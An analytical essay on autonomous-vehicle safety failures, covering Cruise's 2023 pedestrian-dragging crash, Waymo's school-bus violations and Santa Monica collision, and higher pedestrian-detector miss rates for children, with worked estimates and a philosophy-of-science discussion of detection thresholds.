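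Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a factor in the dragging because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user when choosing its response. The software instead misidentified the event. A list of object types, however finely it separates people from things, cannot record that a person has gone under the front bumper.

Once the software had recorded the run-over as a side impact, any response that depended only on that record had to be the same for both. A designer could still have chosen a response that was safe for both, and Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a human to check before it moved, but it waited only a twentieth of a second. Remote assistance staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the pedestrian. According to Cruise's interview notes, one of them saw her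 "flung onto hood" and said that "you could see and hear the bumps", though Quinn Emanuel could not interview the staff to confirm this. A pause of perhaps ten seconds would have given them a chance to stop the car from moving, though it would have briefly blocked a lane.

Koopman suggests that public anger over stranded robotaxis may have led Cruise to clear lanes so quickly. The published reports give no reason beyond the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition. If he is right, the rules for what to do after hitting someone reflected a judgement about inconvenience to traffic.

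The pullover was also unnecessary because the car was already in the outermost lane. An error in its map about the edge of that lane kept the software from treating the spot as a place to stop. The dragging ended because of another error. The woman's leg made the left rear wheel turn out of step with the others, and the software misclassified this as a failed wheel-speed sensor and brought the car gradually to a halt. Without that error, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

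Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and the company kept its fleet running until California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traced the defect to collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year should expect one to ten such collisions a year. Cruise reported that a software update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but did not say whether the update located impacts more accurately or made the car less likely to move after one.

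### Braking for "occupied space"

Just before the impact, the software detected "occupied space" ahead, meaning something it could not reliably identify, and braked hard. Koopman counts this among the things that went right, because the car treated an unidentified object as a potential pedestrian, whereas Uber's software had treated such objects as stationary.

The published evidence for this reading is incomplete. Exponent mentions the presumption that an unknown object is a vulnerable road user only when describing the response after a collision. It mentions only the occupied space when describing the braking. Most of its pages on the subject are blacked out. The braking may not have required any assumption about people, since a car should avoid driving into any solid object.

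By default, a system can give anything it fails to recognise the care owed to a person. This allows it to act morally without a category for what it detects. A person tumbling off a car roof may resemble nothing in a detector's training data, and so may a wheelchair user if the dataset leaves wheelchairs out. With this default, the designer doesn't have to foresee every such case. In the expected-loss rule, it means using a fairly high fixed value for the probability of a person whenever the classifier fails to give a usable one.

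But a default like this fills in only what the object is, not where it is. Cruise's software treated what it had hit as a vulnerable road user, yet the car still drove off with the pedestrian underneath because the software had located her in the wrong place. The car could begin braking only once she was already in its lane, and a tracker that had followed her off the Nissan's roof could have given an earlier warning.

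### The price in false alarms

A car that brakes whenever it fails to recognise something will often brake unnecessarily, and the vehicle behind may hit it. From December 2022 to August 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Cruise's hard braking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 7,632 hard-braking events, whether or not the braking was appropriate. The agency determined that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user.

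That is about one such injury for every 1,900 hard stops. If an injury behind the car were as bad as one in front of it, and braking always prevented the one in front, a hard stop would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a person ahead was above roughly 1 in 1,900. By that crude estimate, a cautious default is reasonable. However, the figures don't isolate the effect of that default. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three causes of unexpected braking, two of which concerned road users close behind the car. Only the third, a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead, resembles braking for an unknown object. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and maintained that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

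An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 after unexpected braking led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists (Claims Journal, 2025). According to NHTSA (2025), the cars might brake hard when, for example, a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist came up fast from behind. Braking to protect one vulnerable road user can therefore injure another. A better planner would assign a hard stop a higher loss when a motorcycle is close behind and a lower one when the road behind is empty, instead of using a single loss for every hard stop, as in the example of the child and the bag.

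### Remembering a person who is out of sight

The software tracked the woman until another car hit her a few feet away. When tracking failed, it stopped taking her into account, which Koopman describes as a "vanishing pedestrian". The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024) compares this to a lack of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. According to the article, human babies have this understanding at four months.

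The software would have needed to remember the woman for only about 2.1 seconds, the time between when it last labelled her a pedestrian and when the car moved off. Koopman recommends accounting for vulnerable road users whom the tracking software has dropped, but doesn't specify how. A simple method would replace a lost person with the region where they could now be. The region would grow at the fastest speed the person could plausibly move, and shrink wherever the sensors detected empty road. The software would delete the person only after finding them elsewhere or ruling out the whole region. Under this rule, the car would have had to stay where it was, because its sensors could not see the ground underneath it and so could not have ruled out that she was there.

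Such a memory would produce false alarms of its own, because a car that kept track of everyone who walked behind a parked van would brake for people who had already left. A false alarm in a moving car can cause a hard stop with traffic behind, but in a car that has already stopped after a collision, it causes a delay. Suppose that waiting for a remote check has a loss of 1 and dragging a trapped person has a loss of 10,000. The car should then wait whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above one in 10,000, and the chance is far higher after it hits a presumed pedestrian.

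Better recognition could also have helped. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of the car's left side camera from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained it on images of legs sticking out from under a car. New training images might have fixed that, but the software would also have needed to treat a pair of legs beside the wheel as a sign that the car was on top of someone.

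### The hit-and-run driver or the design

The two commissioned reports attributed the crash mainly to the Nissan. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident "would never have occurred but for a human hit-and-run driver", but that this was "only part of the story". Exponent found that the Cruise car hit the woman because the Nissan threw her into its path, and listed the Cruise car's failure to anticipate this as a contributing factor. It estimated that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. When Cruise announced the findings, it wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

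Koopman calls the claim about the Nissan "narrowly true". He argues that other people will always cause emergencies and that a robotaxi has to respond to them reasonably. He also complains that Exponent keeps shifting its standard of comparison, crediting the car with a machine's confidence when it accelerates towards a pedestrian but allowing it a human's slow reactions when it fails to brake in time.

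Nobody disputes that the woman was in the Cruise car's lane because of the Nissan's driver. But that driver had no part in the Cruise car's acceleration through the crosswalk, its half-second delay in braking, or the rule that let it move off after hitting a presumed pedestrian. The comparison with human drivers counts against Cruise on the dragging. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Koopman's case against the design rests on two reports that Cruise paid for and chose to publish. He had no other data, and he advises readers to assume that both reports present the company in the best possible light.

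## Waymo near school buses and schools, 2025 and 2026

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and stay stopped until its red lights go out and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side, folds back. During the 2025–26 school year, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly drove past such buses. The violations looked much alike to a bystander, because the car slowed or stopped and then moved off too soon. Waymo has explained one group of violations and federal investigators have described another in detail, and the error occurred at a different point in each.

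### Moving off to get out of the bus's way

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

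NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account of the defect. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the way.

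This feature predated the violations, which began after a software release of 20 August 2025. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction.

Waymo's account implies that perception had worked, since the cars were already stopping for the bus's signals. Unlike Cruise's software, which recorded a run-over as a side impact, Waymo's software classified the event correctly but chose the wrong action. The label "school bus" triggered two rules, one to help the bus get on its way and one to protect the children around it.

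A ranking of two rules has no effect until they conflict. Waymo has not published how its planner ranks or weighs its rules, but a simplified version shows why an old priority could suddenly become dangerous:

| Which rule comes first | Software predicts that the bus will stay | Software predicts that the bus wants to move |
|---|---|---|
| Don't hold up priority vehicles | Car waits | Car drives on |
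| Stay stopped for the bus's signals | Car waits | Car waits |

Before August, the software presumably seldom predicted that the driver of a bus with its stop arm out wanted to move, so waiting broke neither rule and a test of the planner would have found nothing wrong. A test of the new prediction software might not have found a problem either, and the new version may have been more accurate on average. The dangerous case required both the old ranking and the new predictions, so a team that tested either one alone could easily have missed it.

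Waymo could have corrected the prediction, the priority, or both. The remedy it described changes the priority, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This is the more reliable fix because it works whether or not the prediction is right. Even if a bus driver does want the Waymo car out of the way, a child may still be crossing.

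With a strict ranking, like those in nuTonomy's rulebooks, even a confident prediction that the car was blocking the bus could not outweigh the duty to wait. But the car would also have to wait with an ambulance behind it. The designers could add an exception for ambulances, but then the children's safety would again depend on whether the software had judged the ambulance correctly.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but the recall report does not link the two. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed new software across the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November to the defect and reported no collisions.

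The company also argued that its cars could still detect and avoid people while driving past a bus. That ability helps protect a child the sensors can already see, but a bus can hide a child until the last moment, which is a good reason for a rule that applies whether or not anyone is visible. In a letter quoted in The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained of a worse case, in which a Waymo car passed a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, "while the student was still in the road".

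### A wrong answer from a remote worker

Another violation in Austin, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. It took place eight weeks after Waymo had finished updating its cars. The NTSB reconstructed it from video in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

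Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past before anyone answered. A worker in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car moved off and passed the bus with the stop arms still out. The driver behind it did the same, making six vehicles in total. Nobody was hurt.

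The Waymo car did better than four human drivers until it received the answer. It waited because its new priorities gave it no reason to move. The error was a wrong description of the scene, which perception normally provides but a person supplied here. Reordering the planner's rules could not have helped, because a rule about active signals doesn't apply once the system treats the signals as inactive. Better-trained remote staff would not have prevented the autumn violations that Waymo traced to its priority rule.

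Remote assistance still doesn't have to be the last word. The car could treat a worker's answer as evidence and combine it with what the sensors detect. In an invented example, the car's own perception gives a 90% probability that the signals are active, and remote workers answer this question correctly 95% of the time, whichever answer is right. If the two sources err independently, then after a "No" the probability that the signals are active is

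$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{No}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

At a 32% chance that children are getting on or off, the car should keep waiting. A system that treats the worker's answer as final replaces that 32% with zero, and the car drives on. The NTSB has not published how confident Waymo's software was or how it weighed the answer. But the car drove off while the stop arms were still out, so the answer evidently overrode anything the sensors still indicated.

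A wrong "No" is worse than a wrong "Yes" because it sends the car past a bus that is loading children, instead of making it wait a little longer. Waymo could therefore accept a "Yes" at once but act on a "No" only after a second worker confirms it or the car detects the stop arm folding back. The wording of the question also matters, because the car's software sent the worker a factual question and treated the reply as permission to go. The NTSB doesn't say whether the worker knew that.

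NHTSA had already asked Waymo about remote assistance before this incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked what part remote assistance played around school buses, and what criteria the software or a remote worker used to decide that a car could pass one. It also asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses, and requested video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted movements of other road users. With those records, investigators could tell whether a car had misread the bus, made a bad prediction or set the wrong priority. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance.

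### Violations after the recall

Austin's violations are unusually well documented because the district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's letter counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo assured the district that it had fixed the software. Waymo said this on 5 November, when the update had only begun to reach the cars, so some of the five may have involved the old software. Education Week (2026) reported that the district's count had reached 23 by late January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one more violation, on 25 March, which the NTSB added to its investigation.

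On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and that opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March.

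The fix may have made incidents less frequent even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty software was on most of the fleet for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, while the period since then includes most of a school year. At least 14 of the 23 violations in Austin's tally up to January came before the update, so NHTSA's count must also include incidents outside that tally. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can work out a rate without the dates of the incidents and the number of school buses the cars met.

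Waymo's reply deserves some weight in Austin, where the cameras would probably have caught repeated violations during about 20 weeks of school between April and early November. It counts for less in cities where a citation depends on a witness. Even the first case Waymo found in its own records did not lead to a citation.

The later incidents may have more than one cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that a stop sign on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something different from one on a post. A driver who stops at a posted sign can go on when the way is clear, but a driver who stops for a school bus has to stay. A system that had learned a single response to stop signs would stop for the bus and then leave too early, as Waymo's cars did. Koopman doesn't claim that this happened, but it is a third possible cause, distinct from the two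 that have been explained.

Koopman also makes a rough estimate that Waymo's record of school bus violations is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, was confident that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Both could be right, since a car may break the rule more often and still hit fewer children. But the absence of collisions in a few dozen violations is weak evidence for Peña's claim, because most human drivers who pass a school bus don't hit anyone either.

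The school district proposed a remedy that did not depend on finding the cause. In November 2025 it demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., School Transportation News reported. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused to suspend service and considered its fixes sufficient. The demand would have suspended service for more than eight hours every school day, although the cars need to wait only a few minutes at each bus. Koopman mentions two less drastic options: putting safety drivers in the cars, or using the apps that track school buses to keep away from them. Either would have protected children whether the fault was in the system's perception or in its priorities.

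On 30 November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo had issued another recall, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Cars again stopped and then moved, but the cause could be a misread gesture, a conflict between rules or something else, and the behaviour alone does not show which. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the school bus incidents. Koopman expected its final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026, so it may not appear before 2027.

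### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB opened that investigation, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school at about 8:30 in the morning. It then turned left and drove north, past a queue of five vehicles waiting to reach the school from the other direction. The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue, passed in front of it, and ran across the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV.

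The car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight, and stopped almost immediately. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, or 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. The car braked hard and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If those figures are right, perception found the child, the planner gave her priority, and the brakes worked. The NTSB has confirmed the speed of 17 mph but has not published a speed at impact.

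NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had been cautious enough before it braked, given that it was close to a school at drop-off time with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The agency plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to the speed limits.

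Waymo's comparison doesn't answer this question because it puts the imagined human driver in the same situation, apparently at the same approach speed. It therefore measures the benefit of reacting quickly once a child has appeared, but not the benefit of slowing down earlier.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of that gain, which is neither Waymo's nor the NTSB's. By the braking formula used for the Uber crash, the square of the car's speed falls by 2ad before impact. The car approached at 17 mph and hit her at 6 mph, so 2ad is 17² − 6² = 253 mph². Braking equally hard over the same distance, a car would have stopped in time from any speed below √253, or just under 16 mph. A car traveling at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, would not have reached her.

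The human in Waymo's model reacts later, so part of the distance is gone before the brakes come on. That lost distance shrinks in proportion to the approach speed. Applying the same arithmetic to Waymo's figure of 14 mph gives the last column:

| Approach speed (mph) | Impact speed with the car's reaction (mph) | Impact speed with an attentive human's reaction (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6 | 14 |
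| 15 | No impact | about 11 |
| 13 | No impact | about 6 |
| 10 | No impact | No impact |

By this estimate, a human driver who approached at 13 mph would have hit the girl no harder than the Waymo car did after approaching at 17 mph. The table assumes that she came into view at the same distance in every case, that both drivers braked equally hard, and that the car began braking at once. If the car took a moment to react, driving more slowly would have helped slightly more than the table shows.

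The point of impact also suggests that a few tenths of a second more might have let her get clear. She ran in from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width.

### Caution before a child is visible

Until the girl ran out, there was no child in the car's path for perception to label. The morally important fact was that parents were dropping off children at a school, and any of the waiting cars might have had a child about to get out. A driver who notices this slows down in case a child appears. A system can recognise every object correctly and still miss this, because it is a feature of the whole scene.

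An invented example shows what such a system would get wrong. A car passes a 100-metre row of stationary vehicles, and slowing from 17 to 10 mph adds about nine seconds. The example counts that delay as a loss of 1 and hitting a child as a loss of 10,000, and assumes that the car can always stop in time from 10 mph. Slowing down is then worthwhile whenever the chance that a child runs out too close to avoid at 17 mph is above one in 10,000. That chance might be one in a million on a quiet street on a Sunday and one in 1,000 outside a school at 8:30 on a Friday. The expected loss of staying at 17 mph is therefore 0.01 on the quiet street and 10 outside the school, compared with a loss of 1 for slowing down.

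If the planner receives only a list of the objects near its path, the two streets can look identical, with a row of stationary cars and no pedestrian in the road, even though children run out more often on one of them. This resembles the earlier correction for a detector outside a playground, except that there is no object yet whose probability could be corrected. The planner therefore needs another source of information about the situation.

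In Santa Monica, several sources of that information were available. A map could show the school and a clock could show the time. NHTSA mentions other children and a crossing guard in the area. The car had also just taken a passenger to the school. How the traffic is described matters too. Waymo mentioned a tall SUV and NHTSA mentioned double-parked vehicles, while the NTSB, working from video, describes cars queuing for the intersection beside the school. A tall SUV blocks the view anywhere, but a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time also suggests that children may be about to get out.

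A school zone is a simple way to mark such a situation on a map. It is easy to check, but it has a fixed boundary, and on 24th Street the chance of a child running out did not fall sharply there. The planner could extend the lower speed for a block or two during drop-off and pick-up. The lower speed would then have applied where this collision happened, but it would also slow cars needlessly on school holidays and would not apply when a school let its pupils out early. A perception system that recognised a school drop-off from the queue, the children and the crossing guard could adapt to such changes, but it could also fail to recognise one. The two methods can be combined, with the map and clock setting a cautious speed and perception lowering it further or extending it to places the map leaves out.

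A stopped school bus is much easier to handle than a school drop-off, because the bus driver signals with lights and a stop arm, and the law prescribes the response. Parents dropping off their children give no such signal, so the software has to infer what is happening, and its designers have to decide how much delay to accept for a child who probably won't run into the road.

Waymo can fairly point out that its car was 8 mph under the limit and that many human drivers would have been going faster. It has not said whether the software was limiting the car to 17 mph as a precaution or the car was still accelerating after the turn. If the speed was a precaution, Waymo may only need to choose a lower one near schools. If the car was still accelerating, the software may not have responded to the school drop-off at all.

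## Pedestrian detectors that miss children more often than adults

Waymo says its car in Santa Monica detected the girl immediately. But in published tests, pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults, even when neither is hidden.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Unless stated otherwise, the figures here come from the paper's final version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*. Two annotators labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, leaving out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. A person counted as missed unless the area shared by their true box and one of the detector's boxes exceeded half the area the two boxes covered together.

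| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Children missed at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 33.80% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 33.80% |
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 54.93% |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 61.97% |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 69.01% |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 76.06% |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 83.10% |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 92.96% |
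| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 63.20% |

Faster R-CNN missed the fewest children, but it missed them five times as often as it missed adults. CSP had the smallest gap between its miss rates for children and adults, 12.7 percentage points, but it missed half the children. A company that chose the detector with the smallest gap would leave about twice as many children undetected as one that chose Faster R-CNN.

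The percentages imply that only 71 of the 591 children appeared in night images, so the night figure for any one detector could easily be ten points off. The shortage of children at night also lowers the overall gap. The gap was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night, but only 20.1 overall, because about 26% of the adults and only 12% of the children appeared in night images, where every detector does worse. If the children had been spread over day and night like the adults, the overall gap would have been about 23 points.

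An early version of the paper also reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 points more often than light-skinned ones, which explains its title. In the final version, detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians 0.44 points more often on average, a difference that is not statistically significant. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* traces how the early claim kept circulating in the press, and suggests that a better set-up for processing the images made the difference disappear. The gap between children and adults barely changed, from 19.67 to 20.14 points. If the set-up did change, that is a good reason to take the age gap seriously, because it remained after a correction that removed the skin-tone gap.

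In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) had found the same pattern in older software. All 24 of the best detectors in that comparison missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. The test had only 589 pedestrians, 7% of them children, and its photographs of city scenes were not taken from a car. The most accurate detector had one of the larger gaps between its miss rates for children and adults, but it still found more of the children than the second most accurate did. Brandão concludes that choosing a detector is a value-laden decision, since it can trade some people's safety against other people's.

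### Newer detectors and commercial cars

The newest of the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested, YOLOX, dates from 2021. Researchers have since tested better detectors, but have seldom broken down the results by the pedestrian's age. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, points out that the standard datasets have no age labels.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested three versions of YOLOv12 and five pedestrian detectors on 194,909 pedestrians. They compared people by posture and found that detectors more often miss those who stand with their legs together or appear side-on, as someone crossing the road does. Chen and Grant (2026), in *InsightBoard*, had age labels for their images but reported gaps only by gender and lighting. Aly and ElAarag (2026), in *No Pedestrian Left Behind*, trained YOLOv12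 to recognise children, elderly people and people with disabilities, and the model detected 74% of the three groups combined. None of these tests compares miss rates for children and adults, so they cannot show whether the gap has narrowed.

Less is publicly known about commercial cars. Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023) summarises internal Cruise documents reviewed by The Intercept. According to the documents, Cruise knew that its cars had trouble detecting children and would not drive more cautiously near them. These faults need different repairs, because better detection alone may not make a car slow down near children, and a rule for slowing down near them does not help if the car cannot tell them from adults.

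Waymo's cars add lidar and radar to their cameras, and The Argument notes that these sensors also get less data from a smaller body. By Waymo's own statistics, its cars have had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The article accepts that this comparison probably makes Waymo look a little better than it should, since its cars rarely use motorways and mostly replace professional drivers, who crash less. It also argues that the cars should be compared with human drivers, who also find children hard to see. That is a fair test of whether the cars should be on the road. But the 92% covers pedestrians of all ages, and because children are a small share of them, the figure could stay high even if the cars protected children much less well than adults.

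A moving car also gets many chances to detect the same person, while the image tests allow one. The extra chances help less if the detector misses a child for a lasting reason, such as a dark coat, because it is likely to miss the child in the next frame for the same reason. Aly and ElAarag instead simulated their detector as though each video frame were an independent draw with a 26% chance of a miss. On that assumption, it would miss someone ten times in a row about once in 700,000 attempts.

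### Small figures or unfamiliar ones

Detectors may miss children more often because children have smaller bounding boxes in the image, and detectors do poorly on small boxes. Another possible explanation is that the networks learned what people look like mainly from adults. Children have different proportions and, as Brandão notes, they run, play and bend down to pick things up. They are also rare in the data, partly because they are at school when the camera cars drive around.

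Li and colleagues favour the size explanation. They show that children's boxes and the boxes of missed pedestrians have similar size distributions, both confined to the smaller end of the range. This makes the explanation plausible but does not test it, because they do not compare children with adults of the same size. A hypothetical example shows that size alone could produce the whole gap. If a detector missed 60% of small figures and 15% of large ones, whatever their age, and 65% of the children but only 20% of the adults were small, it would miss 44% of the children and 24% of the adults. These rates are almost exactly the averages in the study, even though this detector treats children and adults of equal size alike.

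As a second check, the team randomly removed adults from the test images, down to a fifth of the original number, and the gap remained. This shows that the gap does not come from the imbalance between adults and children in the test images. The check does not test whether imbalanced training data caused the gap, because the detectors were not retrained.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare children and adults whose boxes are equally tall, under the same lighting and with the same amount of the body hidden. A statistical model can do this for all sizes at once:

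$$\log\frac{m}{1-m} = \alpha + \beta C + f(h) + \gamma Z$$

Here m is the probability that the detector misses a person, C is 1 for a child and 0 for an adult, and h is the height of the box in pixels. The function f lets the miss rate vary smoothly with height, and Z stands for lighting, occlusion and the dataset. If β is close to zero, size and circumstances account for the gap. If β is well above zero, the detector misses children more often than equally small adults. The labels that Li and colleagues published should be sufficient for this analysis by day, but the 71 children labelled at night are probably too few.

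Khoshkdahan and colleagues did a simpler version of this for posture. They repeated every comparison using only people more than 110 pixels tall, and the average gaps changed by at most 1.4 points, so small figures cannot explain the posture gaps. That result does not carry over to age, because among people with the same box height, distance from the camera depends on age but hardly on posture. A child who is as tall in pixels as an adult is standing closer, and so appears lower in the picture and often in sharper focus. If anything, this should help the detector, so a gap that persisted at equal pixel height would be strong evidence that it had learned to recognize children badly.

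Comparing children and adults at equal distance would show how much more danger a child is in, and by that measure the study may understate the problem. A child of 1.15 metres is about two-thirds as tall as an adult of 1.75 metres, so where the adult fills 60 pixels, the child fills 39 and falls below the study's 50-pixel minimum. The study therefore counts adults at distances where it leaves out children, who are hardest to detect there. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset of thermal images, calculates that a child one metre tall fills only about 12 to 23 pixels, depending on the camera, at a range it considers critical for emergency braking.

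If detectors miss children more often because children are smaller, sharper cameras, lidar and training on small figures of any age should help more than training on more pictures of children. Extra training pictures cannot add detail that the camera never recorded.

### The threshold and an old dispute about evidence

Whether a detector has missed someone also depends on its threshold. The largest YOLOv12 model that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested missed 51% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0.75, 27% at 0.5, 19% at 0.25 and 5.5% with no threshold at all. Most of the people it missed at 0.75 thus had a box, which the threshold then discarded. (With no threshold, some of the matches will be lucky guesses.)

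Philosophers of science argued about this kind of choice in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) reasoned that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should require more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their job, because accepting hypotheses is part of it.

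In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let whoever has to act weigh the consequences of being wrong. His reason was that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions. For example, a doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey may both ask whether a batch of vaccine contains live virus, but no single standard of proof suits them both.

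If a detector gives a child at dusk a confidence of 0.04 and the threshold is 0.25, perception reports nothing. Rudner's point applies here, because whoever chose 0.25 decided how much a missed person matters compared with a false alarm. That choice may not have been deliberate. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the small YOLOv12 model further on pictures of pedestrians, it missed fewer people with no threshold (3.4% instead of 5.9%) but more at 0.25 (22.9% instead of 19.8%). A team that kept its old threshold after such an update would have changed, without noticing, how much evidence its system needs before reporting a person.

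Under Jeffrey's proposal, the planner would brake for this child, because it receives the 0.04 and, with the losses from the example of the child and the bag, brakes for anything above 0.005. It can also compare the same number with a different threshold for each decision, which a single threshold in perception does not allow. For example, it can ease off the accelerator at a very low probability but brake hard in front of a motorcycle only at a higher one.

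Rudner answered this kind of reply in 1953. He argued that reporting that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is p, and somebody has to decide that the evidence for that is good enough. This can matter for the detector. In an invented test, engineers look at 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.10 and find that 100 contain a person, so the detector appears well calibrated. But 76 of the 950 adult-sized boxes (8%) contain a person, compared with 24 of the 50 child-sized boxes (48%). The reported probability is far too low for child-sized boxes. The planner cannot detect this, so it will make the wrong choice for those boxes whenever its break-even point lies between 0.10 and 0.48.

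A defender of Jeffrey can say that being 10% confident is different from accepting a theory about one's confidence, and that a good scientist keeps revising that confidence. This defense works better for a scientist than for a detector, which gives the same confidence to the same image until its next update. Before each release, someone decides that the detector's probabilities are accurate enough, and whether to check them separately for children depends on how much an error about children would matter. Jeffrey is right about what perception should pass to the planner on each frame, but Rudner's answer applies to the decision to release the detector.

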